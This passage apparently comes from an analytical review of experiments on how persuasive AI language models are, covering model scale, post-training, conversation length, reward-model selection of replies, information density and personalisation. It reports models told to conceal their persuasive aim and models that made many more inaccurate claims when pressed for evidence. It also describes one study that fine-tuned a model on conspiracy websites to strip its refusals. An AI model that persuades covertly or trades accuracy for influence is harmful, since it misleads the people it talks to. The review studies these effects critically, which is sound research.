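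The final answers also left room to move. Average agreement after the conversation ranged from 62 to 75, depending on the experiment and the model's instructions. The highest average, 74.5, came in the third experiment, when the models were told to provide facts and evidence. For that average, at most 77% of answers can have been 97 or above, so at least 23% had room for another three points. Even if the answers were that lopsided, a model strong enough to move everyone three points further would have raised the average by about 0.7 points. With a more natural spread of answers, much more of the three-point gain would show up in the average.

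A scale can also make a rising curve shallower without flattening it. Suppose that a group starts at an average of 60, and treat that average as the percentage of people in support. Raising it to 68 requires an increase of 0.35 in log-odds, and raising it from 68 to 76 requires 0.40. The second increase is only about 15% larger than the first, so the scale would make the curve only slightly shallower over this range.

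The scale is even less likely to explain the plateau for single messages, because the average effect was under six points and the issues were moderate. OpenAI's percentile scores are the exception, because they were already close to their limit.

The scale would matter more if AI became much more persuasive. Moving the group that started at 60 up by 16 points, close to the *Levers* estimate for the most persuasive conversations, takes a push of 0.75 in log-odds. Moving it another 16 points, to 92, would take a further 1.29. A model twice as persuasive in log-odds would therefore move the group by well under twice as many points.

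## Live conversation and training for persuasion

If the answer scale left room for higher scores, a better persuader or format should have been able to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for both in the *Levers* experiments, which *Science* published in December 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, and 42,357 individuals took part.

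Each person rated a policy, such as reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The researchers then randomly assigned the model one of eight sets of instructions, with strategies such as telling stories or presenting evidence. They told it to hide its aim, and to make anyone who already agreed with the policy agree more strongly. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or working from home.

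Listeners received a fixed payment and could leave after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns, or about nine minutes. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, cautions that people may not choose to have such long political conversations outside a survey.

### Conversation against a single message

In the first experiment, about one participant in twenty read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o instead of having a conversation. In the third experiment, a similar share read a message written by GPT-4.5.

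Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's message had a persuasive effect of 6.1 points and its conversations had an effect of 8.8. When they compared the two groups directly, conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 points. For GPT-4.5, the effects were 6.9 points for the message and 10.5 for the conversations, with a difference of 3.60 in the direct comparison. The paper reports these differences as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 points is about 48% of 6.1.

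The comparison slightly favoured conversation, because the models used all eight strategies in conversations but wrote the static messages with only a basic instruction to persuade. In the first round, the eight strategies averaged about 0.3 points more than the basic instruction, so this difference explains little of GPT-4o's lead.

The static format therefore lowered GPT-4o's score. The model, the issues and the answer scale were the same in both groups, and random assignment made the participants comparable. Conversation raised the score above 6.1 points, so 6.1 was not the most these people could move or the most the questionnaire could record. A month later, however, the two formats had almost the same effect.

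This does not yet explain why large and small models scored about the same with static messages. The static format could have hidden a difference only if large models gain more from conversation than small ones do. The *Levers* experiments cannot show whether they do, because they tested static messages from only two models, both large. GPT-4.5 gained 0.66 points more from conversation than GPT-4o did, but the margin of error on that difference is about 1.8 points.

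The experiments also don't show which feature of a conversation makes it persuasive. A model can answer objections, but it also gets nine minutes of a person's time, while a 200-word message takes about one minute to read. To isolate the effect of replying, researchers would need to compare conversations with static texts of the same length and content.

### Why a meta-analysis found no clear advantage

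Earlier evidence that conversation persuades more than static messages was weaker. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* compared seven results from static messages with five from conversations. Conversation had an advantage of only 0.048 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Each result in the meta-analysis, however, is AI's lead over human persuaders in the same format. If conversation makes humans and AI more persuasive by the same amount, that lead doesn't change and the meta-analysis shows no effect of conversation. The *Levers* experiments compared AI in conversation with AI in a static message, which is the comparison needed to judge how much a static test limits measured AI persuasion.

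The estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from a disadvantage of 0.10 standard deviations for conversation to an advantage of 0.20. On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 28 points, that is −2.8 to +5.6 points, so a three-point advantage is well within the interval. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of results in each group. Its list of studies has seven static and five conversational results, but its test of format reports eight and four.

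A second analysis in the same paper adjusts for the model and the subject matter, and finds conversation more persuasive than static messages by a significant 0.49 standard deviations. This result also deserves little weight, because the analysis estimates six quantities from only 12 results and has little basis for comparing the formats directly. All the GPT-3 results come from static messages and all the Claude results from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its static messages were about health. The adjusted estimate therefore depends heavily on assumptions about how much the subject affects persuasion.

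The *Levers* comparisons are much better evidence than either analysis. *Levers* randomly assigned people to a format while keeping the model and issues the same, and found similar results in two separate experiments.

### Model size in conversation

The overall slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in effective compute combines two different groups of models. Among open models with identical post-training, the slope was 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models with their developers' own post-training, it was 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85), which is no reliable sign of a rise.

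The open models' persuasiveness did not plateau over the range that the researchers tested. Conversations with the smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved listeners by 1.2 points, and those with the largest, Llama-3.1-405B, moved them by 8.7, almost exactly the 8.8 that the straight line predicts. A flexible curve fitted the open models slightly better than the line, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it.

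About 11% of people assigned to Qwen1.5-0.5B left without giving a final answer, compared with 3% of the control group. If the people who stayed were unusually patient, the score for that model could be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the slope was still 1.83.

Conversation also revealed a gap between small and leading models that the test of single messages had not. In the *PNAS* study of single messages, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. In conversation, Qwen1.5-7B scored 5.4 and GPT-4o scored 8.4 across the first experiment, a gap well outside the margin of error. In both studies, the researchers post-trained the small model and the developer post-trained the leading model, so that difference alone doesn't explain why a gap appeared only in conversation.

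The two studies used different issues, countries and leading models, and Qwen1.5-7B may have scored well by chance in the first. This is still the best available evidence that the short format hid some differences in skill. The overall slopes do not add to that evidence. The slope was steeper in the static study than in the conversational one, but the static study included tiny models that could hardly write a sensible message.

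### How post-training can hide a slope

Developers' own models could look flat even if size helped every one of them. Suppose that each model's persuasive effect has two sources:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(effective compute) + post-training bonus

A graph of effect against compute does not show the bonus. If the bonus is unrelated to size, it adds scatter but on average leaves the slope at b. If smaller models tend to have a larger bonus, the line through the points is too flat:

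measured slope = b + change in average bonus per tenfold compute

The *Levers* experiments directly measured the gain from a developer's post-training in one model. Qwen1.5-72B scored 6.3 points with the researchers' post-training and 8.7 with that of its developer, Alibaba. Both versions began as the same pre-trained model. Alibaba's version matched Llama-3.1-405B with the researchers' post-training, although Llama had used about 28 times as much compute. It also roughly matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

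If the true slope is 1.83, the bonus would have to shrink by about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute to produce a measured slope of 0.32. Between Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model and Grok-3, it would have to shrink by almost four points in total. A difference of about that size is possible, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored more than three points higher than the August 2024 version.

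Uncertainty about compute also tends to flatten the line, because random errors in the compute estimates weaken any measured relationship between compute and persuasion. The paper's main text estimates GPT-4o's compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but its supplement also lists a figure about four times as high.

Good post-training may give a medium-sized model most of the persuasive skill that extra size would have provided, in which case size really does matter less for the developers' models. The two groups' slopes differed by 1.39 points, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the experiments included only a handful of developers' models, and they don't show whether the slope for these models is really shallow or a steep slope is hidden.

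A limit on how far listeners can be persuaded is easier to rule out at this level, because the newer GPT-4o shifted the views of people from the same pool more than Grok-3 did.

### A change worth a hundredfold increase in compute

Hackenburg and colleagues projected from the overall slope that a hundred times the compute of the leading models would add 3.19 points to a starting level of 10.6. That is less than the 3.50-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

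The 3.50-point gap includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion training. Without these, the gap was 3.15 points, about the same as the projection. The projection depends on the choice of slope. For a hundredfold increase, the slope for models with identical post-training gives 3.66 points, while the slope for developers' own models gives only 0.64.

On any of these figures, seven months of changes to GPT-4o increased its persuasiveness by roughly as much as an enormous increase in scale was expected to, or more. OpenAI has not published enough detail to show which changes mattered, and nothing suggests that it was trying to make the model more persuasive. The newer version may have been more persuasive partly because it made many more factual claims when the researchers asked it for evidence.

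A graph of persuasion against compute is hard to forecast from because it doesn't account for post-training. Persuasion can stay flat through several larger models, then jump when a developer changes the post-training of a model of the same size.

### A second model that chooses the replies

To train for persuasion directly, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model, a model that scores another model's output. They started with 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they knew the listeners' final opinions. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, then after the second, and so on, making a separate training example each time.

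The researchers then trained a copy of GPT-4o to read each partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict the listener's next message, whether the listener would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how the listener would rate the conversation. They cared only about the first prediction, but training on the others helped keep the model from fitting quirks of its training examples.

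In a live conversation, the persuader wrote 12 possible replies to each message in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The reward model scored them all, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring reply. This method finds better replies among those the persuader can already write, without changing the persuader itself.

The table gives persuasive effects in points, with the versions of GPT-4o labelled by date.

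| Experiment | Persuader | Alone | With the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Second | Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 |
| Second | GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| Second | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| Second | GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 11.50 | 0.06 |
| Third | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Third | Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
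| Third | GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| Third | GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

The two open models gained 2.32 points on average, counting the versions that also had other persuasion training. The small Llama model became 51% more persuasive, overtaking the large one working alone and doing at least as well as the older GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. The experiment only partly supports this, because the small model relied on a judge built on GPT-4o, which scored a dozen replies at every turn. None of these experiments tested a small persuader with an equally small judge.

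The average gain for the developers' models was 0.63 points across the second and third experiments. The second experiment found no detectable gain, while the third found a clear gain of 0.80 points.

### Why selection helped the leading models less

A simple model of the method suggests where its gains come from. If the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing one of k replies is

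gain = r × s × m(k)

where s is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the replies, and r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' true persuasiveness. The last term, m(k), is how far the best of k random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 replies, 1.87 for 20 and about 3.24 for 1,000.

Going from 12 replies to 20 should increase the gain by only about 15%, and doubling the gain would take roughly 1,000 replies. A graph of persuasion against the number of replies would therefore flatten even if there were no limit to how far listeners could be persuaded and the answer scale had no maximum. To keep improving, a developer would need a better judge or a persuader with more varied replies.

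Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the leading models gained less because their replies varied too little. The judge may have had little to choose between, which would make s small. The judge might also be worse at ranking replies from models as capable as itself, which would make r small.

In the third experiment, the two strongest models, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, gained most. If listeners had been close to their limit, the most persuasive models should have gained least. This is only weak evidence against a listener limit, because the differences between models are within the margin of error.

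The method could probably produce larger persuasive effects than it did in this study. Each persuader kept to its assigned strategy, so if it was instructed to tell stories, the reward model could not select a reply that used statistics instead. Letting the reward model select between strategies as well would give it a wider range of replies.

### Learning from successful arguments

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They discarded conversations with the weaker models and used a regression to predict each remaining listener's final opinion from their starting opinion, their background and the issue discussed. They chose the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction, which gave them about 9,000 examples after they set some aside for testing.

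Imitation added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. One plausible reason is that one listener's change of mind is a poor guide to the quality of an argument. Some people move further than a regression predicts because they are easily persuaded, or because their answers vary from one occasion to the next. A model that copies those conversations is therefore learning partly from arguments that succeeded by luck. The reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations, so it could compare them with the successful ones.

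Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a different result with static texts. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it on conspiracy websites to overcome its remaining refusals. They then trained it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study. Finally, they used preference optimisation, in which the model learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had persuaded its reader more than the other.

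The experiment assigned 835 Americans to a neutral text, one of the model's three training stages, or GPT-4. Everyone read about ten divisive issues. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments raised the average change in opinion by 73% over the conspiracy-trained model, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added 0.03 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero.

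Imitation may have worked here because the persuasive examples restored the model's general writing ability as well as teaching it persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues had just trained their model on conspiracy websites, whereas the open models in the *Levers* experiments had already been trained on ordinary conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't test a version that skipped the conspiracy stage, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

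The preference optimisation result is poor evidence of a plateau, although it looks like one. With about 175 people in each group, the data are compatible with a further gain of over 0.2 standard deviations. The final stage also reused Anthropic's arguments, which had few ratings each, so one argument in a pair may have scored higher because its readers were easier to persuade. Training on such pairs can stop producing gains long before readers reach any limit on how far they can be persuaded.

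GPT-4's texts moved readers no more than the neutral text did, even with personal details about each reader. This is also odd, because other static tests found effects of around six points for similar models. The study had no preregistered plan, and its results need to be replicated before anyone can conclude much from them about training in general.

### Training with simulated listeners

Human listeners are slow and expensive, which limits how much a persuader can practise. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the human listeners with a language model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher reward.

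Liu and colleagues reward the persuader at each step because a reward given only at the end of a conversation doesn't show which reply helped. After every turn, they take three readings of the simulated listener's internal state from the probabilities the listener model gives to possible answers. The listener model stays fixed throughout training.

Training against simulated listeners removes the shortage of human listeners but adds a limit, because the persuader learns what works on the simulation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) repeatedly recorded people's beliefs during conversations and compared them with those of simulated listeners. Language models given only instructions to act as a listener did not change their beliefs the way people did, and scored 64 on a test of human likeness, against 80 for a human reference.

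A different simulation, which keeps an explicit estimate of the listener's belief and updates it after each message, scored 81. That makes it a more promising training partner, but a simulation that matches people's usual reactions might not react as people would to the unusual arguments a trained persuader might discover. In that case, the persuader's reward could keep rising during training while its effect on people stayed the same.

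## How much information a listener can take in

A written argument can persuade people only if they have time to read it. In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, elite debaters took about 92 seconds to write a typical message of 51 words, or 33 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. A listener could read about seven times as fast as a debater could write, and so spent much of the conversation waiting. AI replies averaged about 294 words and came much faster, so the limit in a conversation with AI may instead be how fast the listener can read.

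### The contest with human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The first three measured opinions on ten UK policies, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap or raising the state pension age. The researchers randomly assigned each listener to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with AI about something non-political. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. The researchers told the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to argue using facts and evidence.

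| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of an online survey panel | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week to prepare | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | Laypeople who won a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose their issues, did research and held practice conversations | 8.3 |
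| Coached debaters | Elite debaters who then practised against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | 13.9 |

The AI figure comes from the first two experiments. In the canvassers' experiment, AI led by 5.9 points. The coaching tool also let debaters review their past results and see what AI would have written at key moments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than AI's average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points.

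In the contest, AI moved listeners by much more than ten points in one conversation. The human results alone might have led a forecaster to conclude that nobody could do this, because they appeared to plateau. Elite debaters beat the tournament winners by about one point, and coaching added only 1.4 more.

### AI at human speed

The second experiment included a version of AI that had to write at the debaters' pace. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for replies of 51 words after a delay of 92 seconds. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

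new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be 45, which would bring the final average down to 51.

At this pace, AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by just over half as much, and they found the slower AI more human.

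The result suggests that AI won mainly because it could write more in the time available. The rules of the contest may have increased that advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A debater who could paste in prepared arguments might have closed some of the gap.

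### The link between claims and persuasion

Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the persuasive effect rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this number. This relationship accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average effects. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

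The results for slowed and normal AI give a rough idea of the slope. Write the line as

effect = a + b × log₂(claims)

so that b is the gain from doubling the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If the slowed AI had the same effect as the coached debaters it tied with, the increase was from 9.7 to 13.9 points, or 4.2. That makes b about 2.6. On this line, the twelfth claim adds about 0.3 points and the thirty-seventh only 0.1.

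The earlier *Levers* experiments also linked more information to greater persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction. Each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points, close to the slope of the later line at 12 claims. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

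The number of claims doesn't fully explain some results. The reward model that chose between possible replies made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive, but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better claims.

A newer model, GPT-5.6, also did well with few claims. In the control group of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, it moved attitudes by 12.6 points with a median of 7 claims, while the line from the contest predicts about 7.7 points. The comparison is loose because that experiment used 60 issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, measured change from before to after without a comparison group that received no persuasion, and may have counted claims more strictly.

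### More claims, less accuracy

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

Models were less accurate when they gave more information. When instructed to emphasise facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. Listeners therefore received about twice as many accurate claims, but at least four times as many inaccurate ones. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared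 with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions.

This doesn't mean that the false claims caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. That test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

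In the 2026 contest, too, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some models' claims were more accurate on average than those of the human persuaders. A persuader can therefore make many claims without a high error rate. But if listeners respond to false claims as they do to true ones, a persuader that runs out of good evidence can still become more persuasive by inventing more.

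### What the correlation cannot prove

Random assignment shows that restricting the AI's length and speed made it less persuasive, but not that the missing claims were the reason, because the restriction changed several things at once. Listeners may take a long, detailed reply as a sign of expertise even if they only skim it. A 92-second wait may also make them lose interest. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

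The 89% correlation between group averages has the same weakness. Persuaders who make more claims may also choose better examples or explain them more clearly. Cause and effect could also partly run the other way, since a listener who is warming to an argument may keep talking, and each extra turn gives the persuader room for more claims.

Experiments that remove facts provide stronger evidence that facts matter. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about conspiracy theories they believed. On a 0–100 scale, participants' average confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points in the normal version and by 3.8 when GPT-4 was told to avoid evidence and reasoned argument. PsyPost reports that, in a study led by Hause Lin, removing facts and evidence cut political chatbots' persuasive power by more than half.

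These experiments compare facts with almost no facts, so they provide little evidence on whether a listener who has already read 30 claims will respond to another ten. A direct test would give one group 12 claims in short replies and another group the same 12 claims padded to the length of AI's usual replies. If the padded version worked as well as 37 claims, length would matter more than information.

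### How long the reading takes

This estimate is the author's own, based on published averages. Reading seven AI replies of 294 words each, about 2,060 words in total, would take 8.6 minutes at 238 words a minute. That is more than half of the typical 14-minute conversation, and would leave about five minutes for the listener to think and type and for the model to reply.

Doubling the number of claims from 37 to 74 would add about 2.6 points if the logarithmic line continued. If it also doubled the number of words, the replies would take about 17 minutes to read, longer than the whole of a typical conversation. Brysbaert found that most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, and this range makes a large difference:

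| Reading speed (words a minute) | Time to read current replies | Time to read twice as many words |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 11.8 minutes | 23.5 minutes |
| 238 | 8.6 minutes | 17.3 minutes |
| 300 | 6.9 minutes | 13.7 minutes |

Suppose a listener with the average reading speed will spend at most 12 minutes reading. They would get through about 69% of the doubled text, or 51 of its 74 claims. The gain over today's AI would then be about 1.2 points instead of 2.6. Text beyond the 12 minutes would add nothing, so a graph of persuasion against the amount of text would go flat there, even though the listener might have been willing to accept more arguments.

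The estimate assumes that people read every word at their normal speed. If they skim, the limit on what they take in could already be affecting AI's score. The estimate also assumes that the whole 4.2-point difference between slowed and normal AI came from the number of claims, and that the line continues beyond the range the contest tested.

The length of the conversations is uncertain too. The first version of the paper gave a median of seven turns, while the November 2026 revision gives six, with an average of 6.5 for AI. Reading 6.5 replies takes 8.0 minutes. The 14-minute median also covers human persuaders, whose conversations included long waits. AI conversations may have been shorter, which would leave less spare time for reading.

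### Choosing better facts

A persuader could fit more claims within the reading limit by using fewer words for each. The slowed AI already did this. If its conversations also had seven replies, it made 12 claims in about 357 words, or one every 30 words, while the normal AI used about 56 words per claim. At 30 words per claim, 74 claims would take about 2,200 words, hardly more than people read in the contest. But dense text may be harder to absorb, and unexplained claims may be less convincing.

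Choosing the claims that matter most to a particular listener could save even more time. In one version of the conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to keep its replies as short as possible while remaining persuasive. The conversations shrank from 1,226 words to 588, and the number of claims dropped from 26.2 to 17.7. Confidence in the conspiracy theory still fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the normal version. The model had mostly cut friendly and rhetorical material and kept the evidence.

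After adjusting for starting beliefs, the shorter replies did better by 2.7 points, but not reliably, since the 95% interval ran from −1.5 to 6.9. The line from the 2026 contest predicts a loss of about 1.5 points when the number of claims falls by this much, which is just inside that interval. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so their experiment can't settle whether a persuader needs many claims or only the right ones.

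In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the participant's own reasons for believing the theory. The message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). This also suggests that a few relevant facts can produce most of the effect. But participants had just explained what evidence they found convincing, so the model could rebut that evidence directly. Someone trying to persuade a stranger about pensions usually has much less information about the stranger's reasons.

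In the contest, the slowed AI could choose which facts to put in its 51 words, but it still did no better than the coached debaters. This is evidence against expecting too much from careful selection. Either the models of early 2026 were not good enough at choosing, or a few well-chosen claims can't replace a large number of decent ones. Repeating the contest with a model trained under the length restriction would help decide between these explanations.

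### Speech and video

Speech at an ordinary pace would make the problem worse. Brysbaert puts audiobooks at 140 to 180 words a minute, so the AI's 2,060 words would take 11 to 15 minutes to hear. He also cites research that put the ideal speed for radio news at 170 words a minute for dense content and 190 for light content.

Speeding up speech would let people listen about as fast as they read, but no faster. In *A Lingering Question Addressed*, Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021) tested the same people on both. Participants read at an average of 269 words a minute. When they listened to the same texts, their comprehension held up at 270 words a minute but dropped steeply at 315. The speed at which people understand language seems to limit both reading and listening.

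Speech could help human persuaders more. At 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 230 words in the 92 seconds it took to type 51. An AI that spoke at a comfortable speed would lose most of its advantage in number of words. If that advantage explains why AI won in text, expert humans should perform much closer to AI in a spoken debate. A large AI lead there would be evidence that AI has some other persuasive skill.

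Voices and faces may also persuade in ways unrelated to the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this an open question but cite earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text. They also cite an experiment in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Charts might convey some comparisons faster than sentences do, but the contest tested only text.

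### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment in the contest measured whether people gave money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed in text chat against Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to explain what a donation would achieve. Afterwards, listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

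In the June version of the paper, AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 17.2 percentage points compared with the control group, or about 17 pence per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.4 points, with an interval whose lower end was zero. In the November revision, the effects are 21.3 points for AI and 6.6 for the canvassers. AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

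Participants gave away part of a small bonus they had just received, whereas AppcoUK's donors had given about £36 on average. The canvassers also had to make their case in writing. The experiment shows that AI's advantage can extend from opinions to a small real action, but it is weak evidence about large or regular donations.

Giving people more facts may not be what gets them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions and sign them with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions of the petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. A combination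 of all the strategies added 23.7 points. Groups that felt they had learned more changed their opinions more, but were no more likely to sign.

This is probably because AI gained most of its signatures from people who already supported the cause and needed a push to act, not another argument. If so, the time it takes to read more facts would do little to limit AI's effect on actions like these. Someone deciding whether to make a large donation might want much more evidence first, but neither study tested such a decision.

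## Personalised and repeated persuasion

When a listener has time for only a few arguments, a persuader that knows the listener can choose better ones. Researchers use "personalisation" to refer to the use of at least three kinds of knowledge about the listener. The first is a short profile, such as age, gender and political party, or a personality test score. The second is the listener's own explanation of what they believe and why. The third is a record of what the listener has said over days or months, which a chatbot can keep in its memory.

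Most experiments on personalised persuasion have given the chatbot a short profile of the person it is trying to persuade. A few have given it the person's stated reasons for their view, and hardly any have tested whether a long record of the person makes it better at changing opinions.

### Stated reasons in conversation

The most precise estimate comes from the *Levers* experiments. In one version, Hackenburg and colleagues added each listener's starting answer and written explanation to the model's instructions. In others, they also used nine facts about the listener's background and politics, to fine-tune the persuader or as input to the reward model used to select replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

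This may understate the value of stated reasons, because listeners who talked to the ordinary version could explain themselves too. After a turn or two, their replies might have given the model much the same information as the written explanation.

Trials on conspiracy beliefs rely more on participants' stated reasons. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants described a theory they believed and the evidence for it, then talked to a chatbot that the researchers labelled as an AI or a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that such conversations reduce belief even when people think the AI is human. These comparisons test the effect of the label, so they can't show how much of the change in belief came from answering each person's own reasons.

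### Comparison groups

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seem to show a much larger gain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They assigned 900 people to ten-minute text debates against GPT-4 or another participant, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

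The odds of greater agreement were 81% higher with a GPT-4 opponent that had the profile than with a human opponent that didn't. That figure combines the effect of the profile with the effect of debating an AI. Without a profile, GPT-4's estimated advantage over the same humans was 22%, which was not statistically significant. The value of the profile is the ratio between the two:

1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49

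so the profile went with 49% higher odds. The original article called this difference significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported that this was a calculation error. The interval runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher, and they now urge caution about crediting personalisation for GPT-4's success.

On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 28 points, a standard conversion turns the debate experiment's 49% higher odds into about 6 points, with an interval of roughly −0.5 to 13. That interval includes the 0.43 points from the *Levers* experiments, so the two results don't contradict each other. The debate experiment was too small to distinguish a large gain from almost none.

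*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared messages that GPT-4 had tailored to their readers with generic messages and with messages it had tailored to the wrong profile. The table gives the persuasive effects in points.

| Issue | Correct profile | Wrong profile | Generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
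| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On NATO, the correctly tailored message was 4.66 points more persuasive than the wrongly tailored one but 2.75 points less persuasive than the generic one, and both differences were statistically significant. Comparing only correct and wrong profiles would have made tailoring look very effective. On average across the issues, correctly tailored messages were not significantly more or less persuasive than either alternative. Each extra fact in the profile added 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

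Renewable energy probably shows a different limit. Support for it was already extremely high, so none of the messages could raise it much.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in donation appeals. Wrongly personalised messages did worst in both of its studies, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one. An appeal that seems to address somebody else can put a reader off, so comparing personalised messages with wrongly personalised ones makes personalisation look useful even if it adds nothing to a good generic message.

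### Ratings, prices and opinions

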